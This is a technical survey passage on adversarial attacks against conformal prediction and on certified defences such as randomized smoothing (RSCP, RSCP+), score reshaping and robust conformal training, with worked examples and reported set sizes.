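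The search works like PGD, with a random start, gradient steps and a projection after each step, but it ranks perturbations differently. Suppose one perturbation puts a single wrong label 10 logits ahead of the true one, while another puts three wrong labels 2 logits ahead, with all other labels far behind in both cases. The cross-entropy loss is about 10 for the first perturbation and 3.1 for the second, so PGD selects the first. A set of two labels is then enough to cover the true one. OPSA selects the second, because with $T = 1$ the wrong labels' sigmoids sum to about 1.0 for the first perturbation and 2.6 for the second. Covering the true label then takes a set of four.

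Bao and colleagues compared the attacks on ResNet-34 networks that had already undergone adversarial training, using several published methods. The adversary could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, with a 90% target, the average set sizes out of ten labels were:

| Training method | No attack | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack | OPSA, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 2.00 | 7.07 | 5.77 | 7.29 |
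| PGD | 4.15 | 4.47 | 4.16 | 4.50 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.97 | 2.66 | 4.02 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 3.95 | 5.40 |
| BETA | 7.06 | 6.84 | 7.71 | 7.34 |

OPSA made prediction sets four times as large on the MART network, but PGD, which was not designed to inflate sets, enlarged them nearly as much. The two attacks differed by at most 0.05 labels on the networks trained with PGD and TRADES. AutoAttack, a common benchmark for classifier robustness, produced larger sets than OPSA on the BETA network, and PGD did so on a network that Bao and colleagues had trained against OPSA. On CIFAR-100, OPSA produced the largest sets for all five training methods in the table, but they were never much more than one label larger, out of 100, than those from the next best attack.

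Prediction sets are smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD on four of the five networks, although AutoAttack usually reduces accuracy more. A likely reason is that AutoAttack is designed only to change the top prediction, not to push the true label further down the ranking.

Coverage stayed close to 90% throughout because Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration images as well as the test images. They did not test OPSA on a predictor calibrated on clean data or on a network with ordinary training.

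### Network traffic that must stay consistent

An attacker can change pixels independently, but the features of network traffic depend on one another. For example, if a record lists a connection's packet count, duration and packets per second, changing the count must also change the rate. Li's 2026 study of intrusion detection accounts for these dependencies in its attack. The adversary controls certain features, such as packet and byte counts on the sender's side, and draws a random change for each, up to a limit of 0.15 or 0.30 in normalized units. A projection then rounds counts to whole numbers, keeps values within the observed ranges, and recomputes totals, means and rates. The resulting records are internally consistent, but real packets may not be able to produce them. Recomputed features may also change by more than the nominal limit.

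The detector was LLaMA3-8B, a language model that Li fine-tuned to classify traffic into five categories. With a clean threshold and a 95% target, the smaller changes left coverage at 39.0% on CIC-IDS-2018 and 9.0% on RT-IoT2022, the two datasets where reweighting fell far short. Coverage on a third dataset, HIKARI-2021, was 84.9%. Doubling the limit lowered these figures only slightly, to 36.1%, 8.0% and 83.7%.

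These changes were random, with no search for harmful ones. On RT-IoT2022 they still reduced accuracy to 15%, which is worse than guessing among five categories.

The stronger attack, which keeps the most damaging of 20 random changes, also needs no gradients, only the detector's score for the true label. On RT-IoT2022, it reduced the accuracy of three language models from over 99% to between 5% and 12%, and their coverage to below 1%. Set sizes gave little warning of this. For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, the sets held 0.8 labels on average under attack, compared with about 0.95 on clean traffic.

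Li also ran an attack that used a substitute model to find changes, without querying the detector. On CIC-IDS-2018 it overturned 66% to 72% of the detector's correct predictions, compared with 78% to 83% for the querying attack. The share of predictions overturned was again a poor guide to lost coverage. With a threshold calibrated on randomly perturbed traffic, coverage stayed close to 95% under the substitute-based attack, and only the querying attack lowered it substantially.

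For attackers of this kind, Li proposes scoring only the features that no allowed change can affect, directly or through recomputation. The attack then cannot change the score, so coverage stays the same even if the adversary knows everything. On RT-IoT2022, five features qualified, including the number of packets the other side sent back. None of 180 attack attempts changed the detector's input, but restricting the detector to these features lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points. Random probing identified the safe features, so the method could miss a dependency that the probes did not trigger.

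### Clean calibration and attacked calibration

When the threshold comes from clean data, lowering coverage is easier than inflating the set, because the adversary has to push only the true label's score above the threshold rather than pull many scores below it. HPS also limits the set to at most $1/(1-\tau)$ labels, since a label enters only if its probability is at least $1 - \tau$ and the probabilities add up to 1. The maximum is three labels at $\tau = 0.7$ and one when $\tau$ is below 0.5. APS has no such limit, so an attack that makes all the probabilities nearly equal brings in most of the labels.

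In the experiments of Gendler and colleagues, attacks on images sharply reduced the coverage of standard prediction sets but left their average size about the same. Coverage can also fall without any change to the question. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) found that coverage in panels of language models fell from 90% to 73.9% when a model's peers unanimously gave a wrong answer.

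If the defender calibrates on attacked data and the adversary keeps using the same attack, coverage stays on target but the sets get larger, and inflating them becomes easier for the adversary than reducing coverage. How much they grow depends on how far the attack pushes the true label down the model's ranking. In Li's experiments with random changes, the true label on HIKARI-2021 was always among the model's top two, and once coverage was restored, the sets held little more than one label. On CIC-IDS-2018, the true label was in the top two only 59% of the time, which explains why the sets there held more than four of the five labels.

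To lower coverage against such a defender, the adversary has to use a stronger attack than the one in the calibration data. On CIC-IDS-2018, the querying attack lowered coverage to about 87% for LLaMA3-8B and to between 76% and 79% for Qwen3-8B.

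## From a bound on the score to a robust prediction set

A defender who calibrates on one attack is still vulnerable to a stronger one. Worst-case defences avoid this by bounding how far any allowed perturbation can move the nonconformity score and enlarging the prediction set to match. They differ mainly in how they obtain the bound, which can come from averaging the score over random noise, verifying the network, or building a network whose output changes slowly with its input. They all turn the bound into a prediction set in nearly the same way.

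### Raising the threshold

Suppose that no allowed perturbation raises the score of any label by more than a constant $M$:

$$S(\tilde x, y) \le S(x, y) + M \quad \text{for all } x,\ \text{all } \tilde x \in B(x) \text{ and all } y.$$

Gendler and colleagues calibrate on clean data as usual, then admit every label that scores at most $\tau + M$. Write $C$ for the standard prediction set and $\bar C$ for the enlarged one. The proof that $\bar C$ has robust coverage takes three lines:

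$$\begin{aligned} Y \in C(X) \;&\Rightarrow\; S(X, Y) \le \tau \\ &\Rightarrow\; S(\tilde x, Y) \le \tau + M \ \text{ for every } \tilde x \in B(X) \\ &\Rightarrow\; Y \in \bar C(\tilde x) \ \text{ for every } \tilde x \in B(X). \end{aligned}$$

By the standard guarantee, the event on the left of the first line has probability at least $1 - \alpha$, so the event in the last line does too. The argument only requires the clean test example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples; the altered input need not be.

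Suppose $\tau = 0.80$, $M = 0.10$, and an input's four labels score 0.35, 0.82, 0.88 and 0.97. The standard set contains only the first label. The robust threshold is 0.90, so the robust set contains the first three. An attack could have raised the second label's score from as low as 0.72 and the third's from as low as 0.78, so either could have been in the clean prediction set and the defender has to keep both. The fourth label's clean score was at least 0.87, so it was not in the clean set and the defender can leave it out.

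If the input was clean, the two extra labels were unnecessary. Prediction sets also grow quickly with $M$. The scores here lie between 0 and 1, so $M = 0.20$ would raise the threshold to 1 and admit every label for every input.

An adversary can still enlarge the robust set. If perturbations can also lower scores by up to $M$, a label can enter the set whenever its clean score is at most $\tau + 2M$. If the four scores given above were clean scores, an attack could lower the last label's score from 0.97 to 0.87 and produce a set containing all four labels.

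### Bounds that differ by input

A constant $M$ must be large enough to cover the most sensitive input and label, although most scores may change much less. Many certificates instead bound the score near one particular input, and a defender can apply them during calibration or at prediction time.

Test-time certification leaves the threshold alone and gives each candidate label the benefit of the doubt. For the observed input $\tilde x$, let $S^{\downarrow}(\tilde x, y)$ be a certified lower bound on the score of $y$ over all clean inputs that could have produced $\tilde x$. The prediction set is

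$$\bar C_{\text{test}}(\tilde x) = \{ y : S^{\downarrow}(\tilde x, y) \le \tau \}.$$

The true clean input is one of the candidates, so $S^{\downarrow}(\tilde x, Y) \le S(X, Y)$. Therefore, whenever the standard set for the clean input contains the true label $Y$, this set, computed from the altered input, contains it too.

Calibration-time certification applies the bound to the calibration data. Let $S^{\uparrow}(x, y)$ be a certified upper bound on the score of $y$ over the ball $B(x)$. The defender computes $S^{\uparrow}(X_i, Y_i)$ for each calibration example, takes the usual quantile of these worst-case scores as a new threshold $\tau^{\uparrow}$, and compares ordinary test scores with it:

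$$\bar C_{\text{cal}}(\tilde x) = \{ y : S(\tilde x, y) \le \tau^{\uparrow} \}.$$

This works because $S^{\uparrow}$ is a nonconformity score. On clean data its values are exchangeable, so $S^{\uparrow}(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1}) \le \tau^{\uparrow}$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. The attacked score $S(\tilde x, Y_{n+1})$ cannot exceed $S^{\uparrow}(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1})$, so it is at most $\tau^{\uparrow}$ with at least the same probability. The worst-case score of the test example appears only in the proof, so the defender never needs to compute it.

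Neither form requires the exact worst case. A loose bound preserves coverage and costs only set size.

With a constant $M$, the two forms give identical sets, as Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*. Adding $M$ to every calibration score raises the quantile by $M$, which has the same effect as subtracting $M$ from every test score. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski extend this to bounds that depend only on the score's current value. Suppose an attack can raise a score of $s$ to at most $g(s)$, where $g$ is increasing, and the lower bound is the inverse of $g$. Then both forms include $y$ exactly when $S(\tilde x, y) \le g(\tau)$, so the defender needs only one certificate, for the threshold $\tau$.

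When the bounds depend on the input in other ways, the sets can differ. In the four-label example, suppose the certificate shows that the second label's score could have been no lower than 0.81 before an attack, but the third's could have been as low as 0.70. Test-time certification then includes the third label, which scores 0.88, and excludes the second, which scores 0.82. Calibration-time certification always admits labels in order of their observed scores, so it amounts to a standard predictor with a threshold raised by an amount that the certificates determine.

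Failed certificates also affect calibration-time certification differently from test-time certification. With $n = 99$ and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest worst-case score. If the certificate gives no useful bound for nine calibration examples, those nine rank highest and the threshold stays finite, but with ten such failures the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains every label. In test-time certification, a failed certificate only adds the label concerned to the set for that input.

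In experiments, calibration-time certification often gives smaller sets, but not always. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) found that it did so on CIFAR-10 with noise-averaged scores. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) compares the two approaches on regression tasks, using bounds from network verification. On one task, the calibration-time intervals were slightly shorter on average at the smallest perturbation limit (0.663 against 0.690) but longer at the largest (1.054 against 0.992).

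### The number of certificates

Test-time certification bounds the score of every label for every test input. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, each prediction requires 1,000 certificates. Calibration-time certification bounds only the true label's score for each calibration example and requires no certificates at test time.

| 1,000 classes, 1,000 calibration examples | Test-time | Calibration-time |
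|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 0 | 1,000 |
| Per test input | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total after 10,000 test inputs | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

The totals are equal after one prediction. At a tenth of a second per certificate, certification for 10,000 predictions would take about twelve days in one case and under two minutes in the other.

The gap is narrower with fewer classes and certificates that take less computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues timed both forms on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, using 204 calibration images and 100 test images. Test-time certification took 3.08 seconds, and calibration-time certification took 0.94 seconds, most of it before the first prediction.

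The threshold in test-time certification does not depend on the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, so a defender can change $\varepsilon$ from one input to the next without recalibrating. Calibration-time certification, by contrast, needs a new set of worst-case scores for each radius. Certifying the whole calibration set can also be a burden, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out for robust conformal risk control, a generalization of conformal prediction that limits an expected loss instead of the miss rate. That method needs the worst-case loss at every calibration point, and finding it is already a certification problem.

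### Inverting the ball

The two forms search in opposite directions. Calibration-time certification starts from a clean input and asks where an adversary could take it, so it uses the adversary's own ball $B$. Test-time certification starts from an input that the adversary may already have altered and asks where it came from, so it needs the inverted ball $B^{-1}(\tilde x)$, the smallest ball around $\tilde x$ that satisfies

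$$\tilde x \in B(x) \;\Rightarrow\; x \in B^{-1}(\tilde x).$$

When the budgets for adding and deleting bits differ, searching $B(\tilde x)$ instead breaks the guarantee. Suppose an adversary may delete up to two bits and add none. It changes the clean input 1110 to 1000, which raises the true label's score from 0.50 to 0.95. A defender who searches the adversary's ball around 1000 considers only 1000 and 0000. If the true label scores 0.99 at 0000, the lowest score in the ball is 0.95. This is above the threshold $\tau = 0.80$, so the defender wrongly excludes a label that the clean set contained.

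The inverted ball allows up to two additions and no deletions. It contains the clean input 1110, so the lower bound is at most 0.50 and the true label stays in the set. It also contains other inputs, such as 1011. The defender cannot tell which of them the adversary started from, so the bound has to hold for all of them.

### Why clean coverage overshoots

On clean data, a robust predictor covers the true label more often than its target requires. Write $F$ for $F_{\text{clean}}$, the distribution function of clean true-label scores. The standard threshold gives coverage $F(\tau) \approx 1 - \alpha$ and the raised threshold gives $F(\tau + M)$. As Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) show in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, the excess is approximately

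$$F(\tau + M) - F(\tau) \;\approx\; F'(\tau) \cdot M,$$

where $F'(\tau)$ is the density of true-label scores at the threshold. If the density is 0.5 and $M = 0.10$, about 5% of true labels score between $\tau$ and $\tau + M$, and clean coverage is 95% instead of 90%. The approximation assumes that the density is roughly constant across that interval. It cannot hold for large $M$, because with a 90% target the excess is at most ten points.

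Rescaling the score does not change the excess, because dividing every score by ten divides $M$ by ten but multiplies the density by ten. To reduce the excess, the defender needs a tighter bound or a score with fewer true labels just above the threshold. Yan and colleagues take the second approach, reshaping the score before averaging it over noise.

Even when the excess coverage is modest, the sets can grow a great deal because the raised threshold also admits wrong labels. If each of 999 wrong labels has a 1% chance of scoring between $\tau$ and $\tau + M$, the average set gains about ten of them.

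Some overshoot is unavoidable because the defender applies the same rule to clean and altered inputs, and a rule that gives 90% coverage under the worst attack will usually give more on clean inputs. If the adversary could raise every true label's score by exactly $M$, coverage under attack would fall to 90%. In practice some scores move less than the bound allows, so coverage can stay above 90% even under the strongest attack. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the robust guarantee only bounds coverage from below, whereas standard conformal prediction also limits how far coverage can exceed $1 - \alpha$.

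### A lower bound for undefended sets

A user who wants small sets can keep the standard threshold and use the same certificates to bound the coverage an attack could remove. An attack that can raise scores by at most $M$ leaves coverage of at least $F(\tau - M)$, by Li's formula for lost coverage. With a density of 0.5 below the threshold and $M = 0.10$, this lower bound is about 85%.

The hard part is estimating $F(\tau - M)$. Gendler and colleagues estimated it from the calibration scores as the highest level whose quantile is at most $\tau - M$. In their experiments with noise-averaged scores, the result was always slightly below the coverage they measured under attack. Massena and colleagues later found a mistake in the proof of this bound. The proof relies on a lemma that requires the level to be chosen in advance, but this level depends on the same calibration data that set the threshold.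 If true coverage under the worst attack is 85%, one calibration set might yield a bound of 84% and another 87%, and the second would be false. Zargarbashi and colleagues repeated the error in their own version of the bound. The discrepancy is probably small with the 5,000 calibration images that Gendler and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, but the result is an estimate, not a guarantee. The mistake does not affect the coverage theorems for robust sets.

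Massena and colleagues repair the bound with fresh data:

1. Compute $\tau$ from the calibration set as usual, and keep it fixed.
2. Draw $m$ further labelled examples, independent of the calibration set, and compute the worst-case score $S^{\uparrow}(X_i, Y_i)$ of each.
3. Count how many of these scores are at most $\tau$. These are the examples that no allowed attack can push out of the set.
4. Convert the count into a lower confidence limit for a binomial probability.

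If 4,250 of 5,000 examples pass, the observed share is 85%, and the lower 95% confidence limit for a single radius is about 84%. The theorem of Massena and colleagues divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ by $2m - 2$ to cover all radii at once, so the user need not know the adversary's budget beforehand. With $m = 5{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the values in their CIFAR-10 experiments, the lower limit for the same count is about 82%. The theorem also gives an upper limit on coverage under attack, but the appendix proves it only with an extra $1/m$ that the main statement omits. At this sample size, the difference is 0.02 percentage points.

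This bound applies to the threshold in use, whereas robust coverage is an average over calibration sets. The bound requires a second labelled sample and examples that are independent, not just exchangeable, and it may fail with a small probability. Because the user keeps the standard threshold, they cannot choose the coverage under attack and have to accept whatever the audit certifies.

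## Averaging scores over Gaussian noise, and the cost of sampling

A useful bound $M$ on how far an attack can raise the score is hard to get for an ordinary neural network, because its output can change sharply between two nearly identical images. Gendler and colleagues therefore average the score over Gaussian noise added to the input, a technique called randomized smoothing. The averaged score changes slowly with the input, whatever the network. They call the method randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP).

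Let $S(x, y)$ be any nonconformity score with values between 0 and 1, such as HPS or APS, and let $\bar S(x, y)$ again be its average over Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$. Write $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ for its inverse. RSCP uses $\Phi^{-1}(\bar S(x, y))$ as its score. This function has Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$, meaning that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes it by at most $d/\sigma$. Therefore

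$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar S(\tilde x, y)\big) \;\le\; \Phi^{-1}\big(\bar S(x, y)\big) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}$$

for every $\tilde x$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The defender can set $M = \varepsilon/\sigma$ and raise the threshold by that amount.

### Where the constant comes from

The smoothed score changes fastest when the original score is a step function, equal to 0 on one side of a flat boundary and 1 on the other. If $x$ lies a distance $t$ inside the region where the score is 1, a noisy copy lands in that region with probability $\Phi(t/\sigma)$, so $\bar S = \Phi(t/\sigma)$ and $\Phi^{-1}(\bar S) = t/\sigma$. An adversary who moves the input $\varepsilon$ further from the boundary into this region raises $\Phi^{-1}(\bar S)$ by exactly $\varepsilon/\sigma$.

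Among scores between 0 and 1 with the same average at $x$, the average can rise fastest for a score that is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Shifting the input makes some noisy copies more likely and others less likely, and the ratio of new to old probability depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of the shift. The adversary gains most if the score is 1 at the copies where this ratio is largest, and those copies fill one side of the boundary.

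The argument's only assumption about the network is that its score stays between 0 and 1, and the bound does not depend on the number of pixels. The size of the noise makes this more plausible. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14, more than a hundred times the perturbation radius of 0.125 that Gendler and colleagues used.

With those two values, $\varepsilon/\sigma = 0.5$. Suppose calibration gives a threshold of 0.80 for the averaged score. The defender adds 0.5 to $\Phi^{-1}(0.80) \approx 0.84$ to get 1.34, and $\Phi(1.34) \approx 0.91$. The robust set contains every label whose average score is at most 0.91. The same shift would turn a threshold of 0.50 into 0.69 and 0.99 into 0.998. The cutoff stays below 1 whenever the original threshold is below 1.

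### Choosing the noise

More noise reduces $\varepsilon/\sigma$ but makes the images harder to classify. For the CIFAR-10 ResNets that Gendler and colleagues used, accuracy was 75% with $\sigma = 0.25$, 64% with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 48% with $\sigma = 1$. They found that $\sigma = 2\varepsilon$ worked well on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Those networks had been trained on images with the same level of noise. The coverage guarantee holds without such training, but the prediction sets are then too large to be useful. When Gendler and colleagues applied RSCP to a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.125$, the sets contained nine of the ten labels on average.

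The defender also has to run the network on many noisy copies of every image. The same copies provide the scores for all labels, so having more classes adds little computation. With 256 copies per CIFAR-10 image, a prediction took 0.031 seconds instead of 0.019 when the graphics card processed the copies together, and 4.9 seconds when it processed them one at a time. On ImageNet, where limited memory restricted the experiments to 64 copies, the time rose from 0.10 to 0.44 seconds.

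RSCP kept coverage slightly above 90% under attack on all three datasets. When Yan and colleagues reran it with HPS scores, they measured 93% to 94% coverage and average set sizes of 2.1 labels on CIFAR-10, 14.3 on CIFAR-100 and 16.6 on ImageNet.

Gendler and colleagues suggest running an attack detector first and using RSCP only on suspicious images, to avoid its overhead on clean inputs. Coverage would then depend on the detector, because if an attack evaded it, the prediction set would not be corrected for that attack.

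### An average that nobody can compute

For a neural network, $\bar S$ has no usable formula. The defender draws $m$ noise samples and computes

$$\hat S(x, y) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} S(x + v_j, y).$$

RSCP uses this estimate as if it were the true average. Gendler and colleagues acknowledge that they estimate the average, and they leave a bound on the error to future work. Yan and colleagues argue that the robustness guarantee is invalid without such a bound, because the Lipschitz inequality holds for $\bar S$ and not for $\hat S$.

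In the example, an attack might raise the true label's average score from 0.80 to 0.90, which is still below the cutoff of 0.91. If the label's score varies between noisy copies with a standard deviation of 0.25, an estimate from 256 copies has a standard error of about 0.016. The estimate could easily be 0.92, and the prediction set would then leave out the true label.

The practical effect seems to be small. Gendler and colleagues found that using more than 256 samples barely changed coverage or set size, and Yan and colleagues agree that the method works well empirically. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the uncorrected sets as asymptotically valid, meaning that the guarantee holds in the limit of infinitely many samples. But experiments can only show robustness to the attacks tested, and RSCP was meant to provide a guarantee against all attacks.

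Putting a confidence interval around every estimate would do little to fix this, because the threshold depends on the whole calibration set and all the intervals would have to hold at once. With 10,000 calibration examples and 99.9% confidence for each, Yan and colleagues calculate a joint confidence of $0.999^{10000}$, or about 0.00005.

### RSCP+

Yan and colleagues avoid this by using the sampled average $\hat S$ as the nonconformity score. Calibration then involves no estimation error, because the defender computes this score directly. The score is random, as in randomized APS, but the rank argument still applies as long as each example gets its own independent noise. On clean data, coverage is valid even with a single noise sample.

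The sampled average does not obey the Lipschitz inequality, so the proof goes through the true average. It needs Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of $m$ independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expectation. In a given direction, the error exceeds

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at most $\beta$. For the true label $Y$ of a test example with clean input $X$ and attacked input $\tilde x$, three inequalities connect the two sampled averages:

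1. $\bar S(X, Y) \le \hat S(X, Y) + c$, with probability at least $1 - \beta$.
2. $\bar S(\tilde x, Y) \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar S(X, Y)) + \varepsilon/\sigma\big)$, always.
3. $\hat S(\tilde x, Y) \le \bar S(\tilde x, Y) + c$, with probability at least $1 - \beta$.

Chaining them gives, with probability at least $1 - 2\beta$,

$$\hat S(\tilde x, Y) \;\le\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\hat S(X, Y) + c\big) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big) + c .$$

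The defender calibrates at the level $1 - \alpha + 2\beta$ instead of $1 - \alpha$, so the clean score $\hat S(X, Y)$ is at most $\tau$ with at least that probability. Subtracting the $2\beta$ for a sampling error leaves $1 - \alpha$. The resulting method, RSCP+, therefore returns every label $y$ with

$$\hat S(\tilde x, y) \;\le\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau + c) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big) + c .$$

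The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality only twice, both times to the test example, so the correction does not grow with the size of the calibration set. The defender never computes the clean estimate $\hat S(X, Y)$, which is used only in the proof. Inequality 3 requires the adversary to commit to $\tilde x$ before the defender draws the noise, so here too the defender must not reuse noise.

### Why the corrected sets contained everything

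In their experiments, Yan and colleagues used $m = 256$ samples and $\beta = 0.001$. This gives $c = \sqrt{6.91/512} \approx 0.116$ and a calibration level of 90.2%. Continuing with a threshold of 0.80:

- Adding $c$ to the threshold gives 0.916.
- $\Phi^{-1}(0.916) \approx 1.38$, the allowance for the attack raises it to 1.88, and $\Phi(1.88) \approx 0.970$.
- Adding $c$ again gives a cutoff of 1.086.

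No score can exceed 1, so the set contains every label for every input. At these settings, the set can exclude a label only if the threshold is below about 0.64. The margin $c$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so with 4,096 samples it falls to 0.029, and the threshold only has to be below 0.956.

In the experiments, RSCP+ with the scores that Gendler and colleagues had used also returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet, for both HPS and APS.

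Part of the correction is avoidable. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable scores possible, but the defender can see how much the scores vary across noisy copies of the observed input. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses that variance $V$ and replaces the second $c$ with

$$\sqrt{\frac{2V \ln(2/\beta)}{m}} + \frac{7 \ln(2/\beta)}{3(m-1)} .$$

For a label that scores nearly the same on every copy, this margin is about 0.07 instead of 0.116, but it becomes larger than Hoeffding's once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.19. It also cannot replace the first $c$, because that $c$ concerns the clean input, which the defender never sees.

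The joint bound is more practical than the figure of 0.00005 suggests. If the 10,000 calibration averages share a total failure probability of 0.001, each may fail with probability $10^{-7}$. Hoeffding's margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the inverse failure probability, so at 256 samples it rises from 0.116 to 0.177. The increase is substantial, but the approach remains usable, and Zargarbashi and colleagues later corrected for sampling by dividing the allowed failure probability among the calibration points in this way.

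### Reshaping the score before averaging

Yan and colleagues reduce the set size with a post-training transformation, PTT, which changes the score but not the network. As the over-coverage formula indicates, raising the threshold does less damage when few true labels score just above it. PTT moves scores away from the threshold in two steps:

1. Compute the scores of the true labels on 500 further labelled examples. Replace each score $s$ by the share $r$ of these 500 scores that lie below it. For true labels, $r$ is roughly uniform between 0 and 1.
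2. Apply a steep sigmoid centred on the coverage target, $1/(1 + e^{-(r - 0.9)/T})$ with $T = 1/400$.

A score at the 89th percentile becomes 0.018, one at the 90th becomes 0.5, and one at the 91st becomes 0.982. The transformed score is nearly a step function of the percentile, so its average over noise is close to the share of noisy copies on which the label scores above the 90th percentile.

Neither step changes the order of the scores, so standard conformal prediction would return the same sets with or without them. They affect the sets here because the scores are averaged afterwards. Both steps must come before the averaging because the Lipschitz bound allows any base score between 0 and 1, but reshaping the averaged score would invalidate it.

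Suppose the 90th percentile is at 0.80, and a wrong label scores about 0.82 on every noisy copy of an image. Its average without the transformation is about 0.82, so a cutoff of 0.91 admits it. The transformation raises its average close to 1. If the new threshold is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.69 with exact averages or 0.90 with both sampling corrections, and both exclude the label.

Before averaging, the transformation reduces the density of true-label scores at the threshold from 1 to $4T$, or 0.01. Yan and colleagues invert this formula in their appendix and conclude that $T$ should be large, but they use a small $T$ in their main text and experiments. The set size depends on the density after averaging, which is harder to predict. On CIFAR-10 without the sampling correction, PTT halved the growth in set size caused by raising the threshold, from 0.63 labels to 0.31, and hardly changed the size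 before the threshold was raised.

Yan and colleagues also analyze an artificial problem with two labels, where the input is a single number and the label is its sign. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma \approx 0.03$, raising the threshold for averaged HPS scores increases coverage from 90% to 100%, with an average set size of 1.15 labels. In the limit where the sigmoid becomes a step function, coverage is 92% and the average set size is 0.92.

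PTT can make prediction sets larger. Yan and colleagues constructed a score that slightly favours the wrong label outside the range of the data, and with enough noise the transformation increased the average set from 0.525 to 0.529 labels. They consider such cases rare in practice. The method needs no training and adds about 10% to the time for computing scores on CIFAR-10, but the 500 examples cannot be reused for calibration.

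### Training for the raised threshold

Their other remedy, robust conformal training (RCT), changes the network. It builds on conformal training, which Stutz and colleagues introduced in 2021 to make prediction sets smaller by simulating calibration during training. RCT adds the noise and the raised threshold to the simulation. For each batch of training images, it does the following:

1. Split the batch into a calibration part and a prediction part, and average the HPS scores over eight noisy copies of each image.
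2. Compute a smoothed version of the calibration quantile, one that has a gradient, and raise it by $\varepsilon/\sigma$.
3. Give each label in the prediction part a degree of membership between 0 and 1, using a sigmoid of the distance between its score and the raised threshold.
4. Adjust the network to increase the membership of true labels and to reduce the total membership of all labels.

Yan and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network. For CIFAR-10, this took about 95 minutes with RCT on two graphics cards, compared with 50 minutes for ordinary conformal training. Without the sampling correction, RCT reduced the CIFAR-10 sets from 2.1 to 1.9 labels, while ordinary conformal training, which does not simulate the noise, enlarged them to 3.5.

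### Set sizes in 2024

With HPS scores, 256 samples and a 90% target, Yan and colleagues reported these average set sizes for RSCP+:

| Data and network | $\varepsilon$ | $\sigma$ | No remedy | PTT | PTT and RCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 10 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 100 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 59.1 (with Bernstein) | not tested |

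These were the first informative sets with a guarantee that accounted for sampling. The paper's improvement factors, up to 16.9 on ImageNet, are harder to interpret because they compare each method with a predictor that returns every label. Comparing the corrected sets with uncorrected sets that use the same transformation is a better way to measure how much the correction increases set size. Under attack, the uncorrected sets had a size of 1.8 labels on CIFAR-10, 10.8 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

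RCT helped only on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it made no difference with HPS and made the sets slightly larger with APS (2.82 labels, up from 2.69).

The ImageNet figure depends on the Bernstein inequality, since PTT with Hoeffding's inequality alone still returned all 1,000 labels. The figure is an average over 50 random splits into calibration and test data, with a standard deviation of 136. This average and standard deviation are consistent with one split in which every set contained every label and 49 splits that averaged about 40 labels. APS gave larger sets on average, at 70.9 labels, but their size varied less across splits, with a standard deviation of 3.7.

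The prediction sets quickly became less useful as the perturbation radius grew. On CIFAR-10, with $\sigma = 2\varepsilon$, PTT and the Bernstein inequality, the average set contained 2.2 labels at radius 0.125, 3.3 at radius 0.25 and 5.6 at radius 0.5.

### Buying smaller sets with more samples

Yan and colleagues also varied the number of noise samples, using PTT and HPS scores:

| Samples per image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
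|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | – | 39.95 | 1,000 |
| 256 | 2.29 | 26.06 | 59.12 |
| 512 | 2.09 | 13.60 | 19.68 |
| 1,024 | 1.95 | 12.43 | 10.34 |
| 2,048 | 1.87 | – | – |
| 4,096 | 1.82 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, sixteen times the computation made the prediction sets about half a label smaller. On ImageNet, four times the computation reduced the sets from 59 labels to 10. This means much of their size at 256 samples came from uncertainty about the average score rather than from the attack. More sampling could also replace retraining. On CIFAR-100, PTT alone with 1,024 samples gave smaller sets than PTT and RCT together with 256.

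The defender must draw these samples for every calibration image and again for every prediction. If time grows in proportion to the number of samples, 1,024 samples for one ImageNet image would take about seven seconds on the graphics card that Gendler and colleagues used. The 24,750 calibration images in the experiments of Yan and colleagues would take about two days. Newer hardware is much faster than that card, which dates from 2017, but sampling still takes roughly the same multiple of the time needed for a single pass. Methods published in 2025 reduce the number of samples. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski need about 150 per image on CIFAR-10, and Zargarbashi and colleagues need only one.

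## Tighter and cheaper certificates from random noise

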